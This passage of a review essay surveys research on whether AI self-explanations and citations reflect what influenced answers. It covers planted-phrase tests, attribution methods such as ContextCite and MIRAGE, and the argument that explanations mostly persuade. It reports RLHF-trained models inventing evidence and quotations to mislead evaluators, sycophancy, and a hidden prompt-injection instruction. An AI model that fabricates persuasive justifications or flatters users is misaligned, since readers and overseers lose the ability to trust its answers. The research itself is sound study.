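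In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 a year, and cited her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. But Mayne and colleagues didn't find that models were generally hiding social bias. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. They think models mostly struggle to put into words how they weigh the relevant facts. They leave open whether a model with an incentive to conceal its reasons would explain itself equally well.

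### Beyond two-way choices and model readers

The test used one sampled answer per input, which can make a model whose answers vary look less faithful than it may be. To estimate the effect, Mayne and colleagues sampled two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score a perfect predictor could achieve. That score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Repeated sampling is also the only way to test a claim that a choice was arbitrary, which GPT-5.2 once made.

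Free text is harder to test than a choice between two answers. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the wording.

Karvonen and colleagues got around this by predicting whether a particular behaviour would appear, and their results are much less favourable to self-explanation. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They then asked two Qwen models to explain behaviours of this kind and gave the explanations to five predictors, but the explanations didn't help any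 of them. After the Qwen models were trained on thousands of worked explanations, their own explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models described causes confidently and were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ. A model that judges an employee from a dozen listed facts can identify the few that usually matter, but it has no such list when it makes a strange mistake in a long conversation, where the cause may be something as unlikely as a variable's name. Self-explanations may therefore work better in routine cases than when something has gone wrong, which is when people are most likely to ask for them.

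The predictors in these experiments were models, and people seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Model predictors in the same study gained about 15 to 30 percentage points in accuracy, although on a larger set of questions. A sample of 28 is too small to measure a two-point change reliably, but the result is still a reason not to assume that explanations help people as much as they help models.

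It is also unclear which kind of self-explanation to prefer. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more informative than their reasoning traces, which were five times as long. The study with volunteers found no clear difference between step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer. In Hong and Roth's reading-comprehension study, however, reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points and justifications raised it by only 3 to 4. They also tested explanations that the answering model hadn't written. Software altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer, and the predictor received that sentence in a fixed template. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, several times the gain from the model's own justifications.

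## The view that influence should be measured, not reported by the model

When a model writes its own citations, it is reporting which documents it used, and that report can be wrong. Wallat and colleagues showed this by taking a phrase that a model had cited in an answer, pasting it into a document that did not make the claim, and asking the question again. The model often cited the altered document too.

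People who hold this view don't consider a model's own account of its sources good evidence of which documents influenced its answer. They would rather work that out by changing the model's input or examining its internal signals. They care about citation faithfulness, which requires that a document influenced the claim and also supports it.

### Planted phrases

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real user questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. One question was who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of the passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the unrelated words "Carl Weathers" added at the end. On the second run, the model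 gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document. The counts below cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the original statement reappeared in the second answer, because in the others they had no matching statement whose citations they could compare.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases counted | Cases in which the model cited it |
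|---|---|---|
| A random document from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The planted phrases were usually about four tokens long, too short to make a claim alone. But in a document on the right topic, a name might be enough to suggest the claim. Wallat and colleagues therefore took the cases in which the model had cited a planted document and gave the model only that document. It reproduced the statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30% to about 40% when it had the genuine documents it originally cited. Most planted documents were therefore probably not enough to produce the answer. This check is weak, however, because the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from the genuine documents.

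The paper's abstract gives the result as "up to 57% of citations", but 57% is a share of planted documents. It is the highest of three rates, and it comes from testing a compressed version of one older model on a task designed to mislead it. The figure doesn't show how often that model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, let alone those of current assistants.

The test also doesn't show that the answers came from the model's training. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have read the actor's name in the two genuine passages and then cited every passage that contained it. The Nixon citation would still be unfaithful, but the cause would be word matching rather than post-rationalisation.

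### How one model decides to cite

There is also evidence of word matching inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as it decided whether to add a citation to a one-fact answer. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

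Once the model had written the answer, it could either open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference as the difference between the scores it gave these two tokens. They then copied one internal signal at a time from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and calculated how far the preference moved:

Effect = (preference after the swap − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

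An effect of 0 means the copied signal did not change the run with the irrelevant document. An effect of 1 means it made the model as inclined to cite as it was with the relevant document.

The signals come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and from layers called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each word separately. Van Dort and Heuss found that an early MLP layer added information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and that this information then passed to the same word in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the signal at that one word could restore or break the citation. They interpret the signal as a sign that the name also appears in the document.

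Components in the middle layers seem to add further checks. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, while restoring any single head typically recovered only 10–30% of it. The last layers combine the results into a decision. The signal at the answer word, such as "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

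The experiment's design may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant sentences matched the relevant ones in structure and type of fact, so the names were the main way to tell them apart. A careful human reader would have relied on the names too. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't establish that the two processes are separate.

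They then tried to repair bad citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly omitted, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

The repair transferred poorly to questions that need facts from several documents. On 6,808 such questions, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others from 0.1% to 2.4%. The strict scoring counted some near misses as failures, such as "from Document 1" in place of a bracketed number, but the model still failed on nearly every question. On the full set of single-document questions, the same adjustment also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents.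 The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites in general, and strengthening them doesn't tie a citation to the document that shaped the answer.

### ContextCite

Measuring influence doesn't require an understanding of the model's internal workings. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe a method that deletes parts of the context and records what happens to the answer. It can use whole documents, paragraphs or single words as its units, which the paper calls sources, but normally uses sentences. Once the model has written an answer, the method works as follows:

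1. Choose a random subset of the sources to keep, giving each source a 50% chance of staying, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original answer from what remains. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, because it can assign a probability to any given text.
3. Convert the probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat these steps for a number of random subsets, typically 32.
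5. Find the weights that best fit the formula below.

log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first source stayed and 0 if the method deleted it, and so on for the other sources. The constant *b* is the estimated log-odds with every source deleted. Each weight measures its source's influence by estimating how much the source adds to the log-odds of the answer. The method uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a sum of weights can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

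An ordinary fit would need at least as many deletions as there are unknown numbers in the formula. ContextCite needs fewer because it uses a fitting method called the lasso, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The lasso suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of *n* sources matter, the number of deletions needed grows roughly as *k* log *n*. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

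The method can also examine a single statement within a longer answer by calculating the probability of that statement given the words before it. For example, Llama-3-70B was asked to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The three sentences containing the facts needed for this answer had the highest weights: 7.96 for the one with the album's release date, 5.17 for the one listing King Crimson among his collaborators, and 4.88 for the one naming him as the album's artist. A sentence about the album's Grammy nomination came next, with 2.93. It doesn't support the answer, but its presence apparently made the answer more likely.

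A source can also have a large weight when the model misreads it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a search for text that supports the claim may find nothing, but ContextCite should identify the misread sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions and news articles. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of other random deletions. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting one sentence at a time and choosing the sentences most similar to the answer. Because both tests measure only the effects of deletion, they show that ContextCite estimates those effects efficiently, but leave open whether deletion captures what people mean by influence.

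### When two documents state the same fact

Deletion is least reliable when documents repeat information. Suppose documents A and B both contain the fact needed to answer a question. The log-odds of the answer are 4 (a probability of about 98%) if the model has at least one of the documents, and −2 (about 12%) if it has neither.

| Documents kept | Actual log-odds | Log-odds from the linear fit |
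|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 5.5 |
| A only | 4 | 2.5 |
| B only | 4 | 2.5 |
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 |

Deleting either A or B alone leaves the log-odds at 4. A method that deletes one document at a time therefore assigns each zero influence, even though deleting both lowers the log-odds sharply.

A linear fit to all four rows does better. With no penalty on large weights, A's weight is the average log-odds when A is present minus the average when it is absent:

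*w*_A = (4 + 4)/2 − (4 − 2)/2 = 4 − 1 = 3

B's weight is also 3 by the same calculation, and the constant is −0.5. The method now assigns influence to both documents and correctly predicts that deleting both would reduce the log-odds by 6. But it also predicts a drop of 3 from deleting just one, when the real drop is zero. No set of weights can fit this case exactly, because the effect of deleting one document depends on whether the other is there.

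The estimate gets worse with more copies. With five documents that state the same fact, the weight of each falls to 6/16, or 0.375, and the lasso penalty may reduce that to zero. A random subset also has only a 1 in 32 chance of omitting all five. If the method tries 32 subsets, there is a 36% chance that none of them omits all five, and the method then detects no influence at all. This matters for web search, where many of the retrieved pages may repeat one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail in such cases, and suggest setting aside a few deletions to check its predictions.

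ContextCite measures whether the model needed a document to give its answer, which is not quite the same as whether it used the document. A model that learned the answer in training, and would confidently say "Berlin" with no documents, will give the same answer whichever documents are deleted. Every document therefore gets a weight near zero, even if the model copied the word from one of them.

Deleting a document also can't show whether the model would have followed it if its content had been different. A model might give the correct dosage of a drug without any article, but switch to a wrong one if an article reported it. Testing this requires altering the article instead of removing it. Wallat and colleagues argue that if the relevant information in a faithfully cited document changes, then either the model's statement or the way it reaches the statement should change too. They left that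 test to future work because a model that keeps its answer may have switched to other evidence, which current methods can't reliably detect.

Some failures occur because sentences depend on each other. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first. ContextCite keeps the first sentence while it examines the second, so it may find no source for the man's age. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then what "he" does, removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

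### Cheaper estimates from attention and internal signals

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and one set of deletions works for every statement in the answer. A product could also run the check only when a user asks for it. Even so, that much computation would be hard to justify for every answer from a heavily used assistant.

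Attention weights can indicate influence with less computation. As a model writes each word, its attention heads assign these weights to the earlier words, so no extra model runs are needed. The simplest approach is to average the weights over all the heads. In the ContextCite tests, this worked almost as well as deletion for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so nobody could rely on it for a new model.

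One likely reason is that different heads attend to different things. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model answering a question about the shortest field goal a kicker made in an American football game. When the model listed the distances of his three goals, one head attended to those numbers in the match report, while others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging across heads mixes the useful head's attention with the rest.

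Their method, called AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

influence of a source = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention that the head pays to the source)

AT2 learns the coefficients by predicting the effects of random deletions. Training takes 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, estimating the influences on a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. The estimates were about as good as those from deletion methods that need many runs per answer, and a general training set worked about as well as one matched to the task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to link a model's final answer to sentences in its reasoning trace. Since AT2 learns from deletions, it probably has the same difficulty with repeated facts as deletion methods do.

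*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the documents. A large shift means that the word depends on the documents. For each such word, MIRAGE finds the word the model rates most likely without them. It then uses gradients, which estimate how small changes in the input would affect the output, to find the parts of the documents that favoured the actual word over the alternative. It cites the documents that contain those parts.

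On 1,144 answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched human annotations about 83% of the time without any tuning. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84% with English translations and 68% without them. Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with the citations that two 7-billion-parameter models wrote themselves on ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions. MIRAGE's score for citation quality, which combines precision and recall, was much higher for one model (45.6 against 30.6) and slightly higher for the other (27.6 against 26.0). The models' own citations were a weak baseline, because the models often didn't follow the instruction to cite and left more than half of their sentences without a citation.

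The comparisons measured how often MIRAGE agreed with the annotators, or with the separate model on ELI5, about which documents supported the answer. Neither the annotators nor that model could observe what had influenced the answering model. High scores show that the documents MIRAGE identifies are often the ones that support the answer, but the case for measuring influence rests mainly on cases where the documents that influenced an answer differ from those that support it.

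In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model had to explain how a library book sets off an alarm, and its answer said that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. The model cited a document about security systems, which explained that a code can silence an alarm that has already gone off. MIRAGE gave the sentence no citation. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document does not support the sentence. But a keypad is an odd thing to mention in connection with a library book, and the model probably got the idea by misreading that document. If so, MIRAGE missed the kind of influence it should detect. Deleting the document and recalculating the probability of the sentence would help to test this.

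In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use deletion, but remove only one sentence at a time. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's predictions at every word of the answer before and after each removal. It measures the difference at each word with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1 bit, then adds up the results over the answer. In one test, a model answered that a mosquito has two wings. The method picked out the sentence stating that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and the largest shift came at the word "two".

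Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD identified the sentence annotators had labelled as containing the answer more often than earlier methods did, by an average of about 10.7%. The method needs one run for each sentence, so it takes fewer runs than ContextCite's usual 32 only when the context is short. In their longest dataset, contexts averaged about 94 sentences.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Cost for each answer | What it needs from the model |
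|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Deletes random subsets of the context | About 32 runs | Probability of a given answer |
| AT2 | Combines attention from different heads | Less than one run, after a large one-off cost | Attention weights |
| MIRAGE | Compares predictions with and without documents, then uses gradients | A run without documents, plus a gradient calculation for each word that depends on them | Full access to the model |
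| ARC-JSD | Deletes one sentence at a time | One run per sentence | Probabilities of all possible next words |

ARC-JSD can also show that the model used no evidence. If no sentence scores above 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues would label the answer as having little evidence behind it, reasoning that the answer came from trained-in knowledge or that the documents were irrelevant. Wallat and colleagues similarly propose that a system either omit the citation for a claim made from memory or name "model memory" as the source.

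Such a label would be useful, but removing one sentence at a time is an unreliable way to produce it. If documents A and B state the same fact, removing either may change almost nothing, and the method could indicate that the model used no evidence when it had two good sources. The label would be wrong most often for facts that several documents agree on. MIRAGE can have the opposite problem of citing every document that repeats a fact.

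### Training a model to cite what influenced it

SelfCite, a 2025 method that Li and colleagues summarise in their review of earlier work, uses deletion to train a model to write better citations. A citation scores higher if removing the cited text makes the answer less probable, which shows that the text was necessary, and if keeping only the cited text does not, which shows that it was sufficient. Training on pairs of better and worse citations then makes the model more likely to write the better ones.

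This lets developers train a model to cite the passages that influence its answers, without asking people to label them. Most of the extra computation happens during training, and the finished model can cite its sources as it writes, without deleting passages for each answer. The reward also discourages the behaviour in the *Rocky* test. Removing the Nixon passage would barely change the probability of "Carl Weathers", and keeping only that passage would probably reduce it.

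The trained model's citations are still its own report. Training should make them match measured influence more often, but it can't guarantee that any particular citation does. The model may learn which sentences usually matter for a type of question and cite those even when it relied on something else. Someone who needs to be sure about one answer would still have to run the deletions. The reward for necessity also works less well when two sources state the same fact, because removing only one has no effect, so citing both would earn a better reward.

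### Influence from training data

When the supplied documents have no measurable influence on an answer, a reader may want to know where in the training data it came from. OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches in the training data, but these can't show which documents influenced the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been left out of training. The model may also have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently, which a search for exact matches would miss.

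Applying the deletion test to training data would mean removing a document and retraining the model. Researchers have done this on a smaller scale with a method called datamodels. They train many copies of a model on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts how each training example affects a given output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that ContextCite is nearly the same method, with sentences in place of training examples. It is practical because deleting a sentence requires running the model once more, not retraining it.

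Influence functions use calculus to avoid the retraining. They estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one training example had counted slightly more or less, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer. The exact calculation is far too big for a large language model, so researchers approximate it. The highest-scoring documents may also be unrelated to the answer, as Worledge and colleagues noted, so a reader often could not use them to check the claim.

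Influence estimates come closer than verbatim matches to showing what caused an answer, but they require a lot of computation, are approximate and are hard to interpret. Neither method can yet reliably show an ordinary user the source of a fact that came from the model's training.

### What measured influence offers a reader

Advocates of checkable sources would reply that a reader needs support for a claim, regardless of where the model got the claim, and that a reader who has a good supporting page gains nothing from a table of influence weights.

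The reply is convincing for claims that readers actually check, but weaker when the influence comes from text that no one would cite. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page to make an assistant give a false answer. An accurate list of supporting pages would not reveal the instruction, because an instruction isn't evidence for anything. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such attacks, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Supporting citations also won't help a developer find out why an assistant gave a strange answer.

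Knowing which sentences influenced an answer can also make it easier to check whether the context supports it. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most influenced each of Llama-3-8B's answers. They then showed the model only those sentences and asked whether its answer was correct. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the whole context. If the text that produced an answer doesn't support it, we have good reason to doubt the answer. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter context, since the model also answered questions better when given only the most influential sentences.

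Outsiders can currently rarely make these measurements. Only people who have the model itself can see its attention weights and gradients, and ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which many commercial services don't provide. A user of a closed assistant could delete a document, ask the question several times and count how often the answer changes, but this would be slow and detect only large effects. The companies that run the assistants could take proper measurements, but readers would have to trust the company's report instead of the model's.

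The evidence also comes mostly from small models and simple tasks. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model with 8 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion, and the main tests of ContextCite and AT2 used models with at most 8 billion. Li and colleagues, however, included a model with 80 billion. Larger models learn more in training, so their answers may more often stay the same when the documents are deleted.

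Research agents raise a further problem because they choose what to read. Deleting a page from the final context doesn't show what the agent would have done if it had never seen the page. It might have run different searches and found different sources. To measure the page's full influence, a developer would have to repeat the whole investigation without it, probably several times, since an agent may make different choices on each run.

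## The view that added explanation mostly persuades

Few readers can test an answer by deleting documents and rerunning the model, and many won't open a link, so they judge an answer largely by how it reads. Sceptics of added explanation think that links, reasons and reasoning traces therefore mainly persuade, making both right and wrong answers more believable. Their complaint is about plausibility more than faithfulness, since even a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer can convince a reader that the answer is right.

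The sceptics use several terms for the danger. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of "false trust". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use the term "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They also cite another group's term, "adversarial helpfulness", for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

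### The argument from preference training

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the assistant learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model like the one that predicted raters' preferences for WebGPT. Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers but usually train on the score, which has the same weaknesses as hurried human approval.

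The sceptics add that raters like fluent, detailed and well-referenced answers, and that checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. A false answer with a convincing justification can therefore be rated as highly as a true one. Training on these ratings then makes convincing justifications more common, but doesn't improve the content that raters didn't check.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment that varied how assertive answers were. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. Their overall scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people and reward models tended to prefer truthful answers, but sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer, meaning one that agreed with a user's mistake.

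According to the mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a model more sycophantic only if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers it already writes. The same reasoning should apply to empty justification. If 20% of a model's drafts cite impressive but irrelevant pages, training will make such drafts more common when they make up 40% of the high-reward drafts, and rarer when they make up only 10%.

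The newest evidence on sycophancy is mixed on whether the condition holds. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results on whether models are already sycophantic before any preference training. The ratings may therefore encourage agreement only in some situations, and may not be its only source.

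### Search Arena

The best evidence on citations comes from a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous assistants with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another, and added features such as length and number of citations:

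log-odds that A beats B = difference in model strength + Σ *β* × (A's feature − B's feature)

A positive *β* means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. *β* was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one that scored one unit higher on the study's normalised citation scale would be expected to win about 55% of votes.

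Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered a related topic or nearly supported a claim that the assistant had overstated, and a voter could easily mistake such a page for support.

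This pattern fits the sceptics' argument, because a developer who trained on these votes would reward irrelevant links almost as much as good ones. But the analysis is correlational. Answers with more links may also draw on more material, and voters may have liked the material rather than the links. Voters also took some account of the sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question. The votes record which answer people preferred, not whether they believed it, and only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact.

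### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested this argument with human evaluators. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

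| Task | What training rewarded | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes from a general chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Before training, bad arguments were often easy to spot, for instance because they started in favour of answer A and ended in favour of B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model made up quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

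Wen and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models in the reading task never received the story, and that the model being trained received so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but not more correct. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

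The critics repeated the second reading experiment with a newer model, step-by-step prompting and the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Their own control experiment doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original problem. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that these experiments show how strong it is.

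Because of this dispute, the argument depends mainly on how hard an answer is to check. A reward model can favour the right answer if it can compare answers with the story, but if it is given only the argument, it can reward little except how the argument sounds. Systems that cite sources can have the same weakness. GopherCite's reward model, for example, was given the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page.

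### Reasoning traces as "intermediate tokens"

The argument from preference training applies less clearly to raw reasoning traces, because developers typically reward a correct final answer without directly rewarding or penalizing the content of the trace. Kambhampati and colleagues distrust traces, which they prefer to call "intermediate tokens", for a different reason. They deny that a trace records how the model reached its answer. They argue that it reads like human reasoning because the model learned from human text, so an "aha" in the trace is no evidence of a sudden insight.

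Their main evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search steps taken by a standard route-finding algorithm called A\*, and the resulting path. Because A\* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every trace the models wrote. Valid traces and correct paths were only loosely correlated. The researchers also trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models found correct paths about as often as the first models, or more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that a consistent format may matter more than the content.

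The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without being a valid derivation of them. It doesn't show that the traces of large assistants, which learned from vast amounts of ordinary reasoning, are equally meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may be interpretable, but think this may be accidental and users can't rely on it. They advise people to check the answer itself, using a program that verifies solutions if there is one. That works for a maze or a timetable, but few medical or legal questions have such a program.

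### Explanations before chatbots

This worry predates today's assistants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier studies crediting explanations with improving human decisions, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their results, whether or not it helped them understand anything.

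Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

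Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when shown only the AI's confidence and 88% when also shown highlights. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

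The evidence about wrong answers is limited, because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews and seven in the 20 logic questions. The logic questions also favoured the sceptics, because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone and at the same length. This removed most of the difference in quality that might have warned a reader about a wrong answer.

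### Two acceptance rates

The hotel reviews show why overall accuracy can't separate persuasion from information. Two rates can:

- Acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown
- Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The gap between how often readers accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones measures discrimination, their ability to tell the two apart. An explanation that only persuades raises both rates equally, while an informative one widens the gap.

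Suppose readers see 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With no explanation, they accept 12 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these numbers to 15 and 11, so the readers are more trusting but still judge 24 of the 40 answers correctly. An informative explanation might raise the first number to 15 and lower the second to 6, so that they judge 29 correctly. The last column of the table applies the same rates to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

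| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgements, AI right half the time | Correct judgements, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60% | 60% |
| With persuasion | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 60% | 72% |
| With information | 75% | 30% | 45 points | 72.5% | 74.5% |

With the more accurate AI, persuasion alone raises correct judgements from 60% to 72%. A company that measured only this figure could conclude that its explanations helped users judge answers, when they had only made users more likely to agree.

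The gap is a rough measure when readers accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Readers whose ability hasn't changed, but who become much more lenient, might go from accepting 60% and 40% to accepting 95% and 87%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 because neither rate can exceed 100%. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(acceptance of right answers) − *z*(acceptance of wrong answers)

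Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. If readers' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, *d*′ stays the same (about 0.5 in this case) when only leniency changes.

Training can also raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, which is worse than pure persuasion. In Wen and colleagues' second reading experiment, acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than 20 points, while the approval and error rates imply that acceptance of right answers rose by only about two, if the model's accuracy stayed near 50%. The flaws in the setup affect this estimate too, but it shows why an experiment should report both rates. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports both. It calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but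 not informative", although its figures show a wider gap between the two rates with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone.

### When persuasion tracks correctness

Defenders of explanation can reply that there is nothing wrong with persuading readers if good reasons accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. True claims are usually easier to support than false ones. A juror who can't investigate a crime still learns something from which lawyer has the better argument, and a reader may learn from a model's argument in the same way. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help the reader, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed.

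Sceptics can answer that training may weaken the link between muddled arguments and wrong answers, which is what makes muddle a useful warning. If raters mark answers down for muddle but can't detect the underlying error, training will make the arguments clearer without correcting the error. Wen and colleagues describe this change in their reading task, although their flawed setup doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

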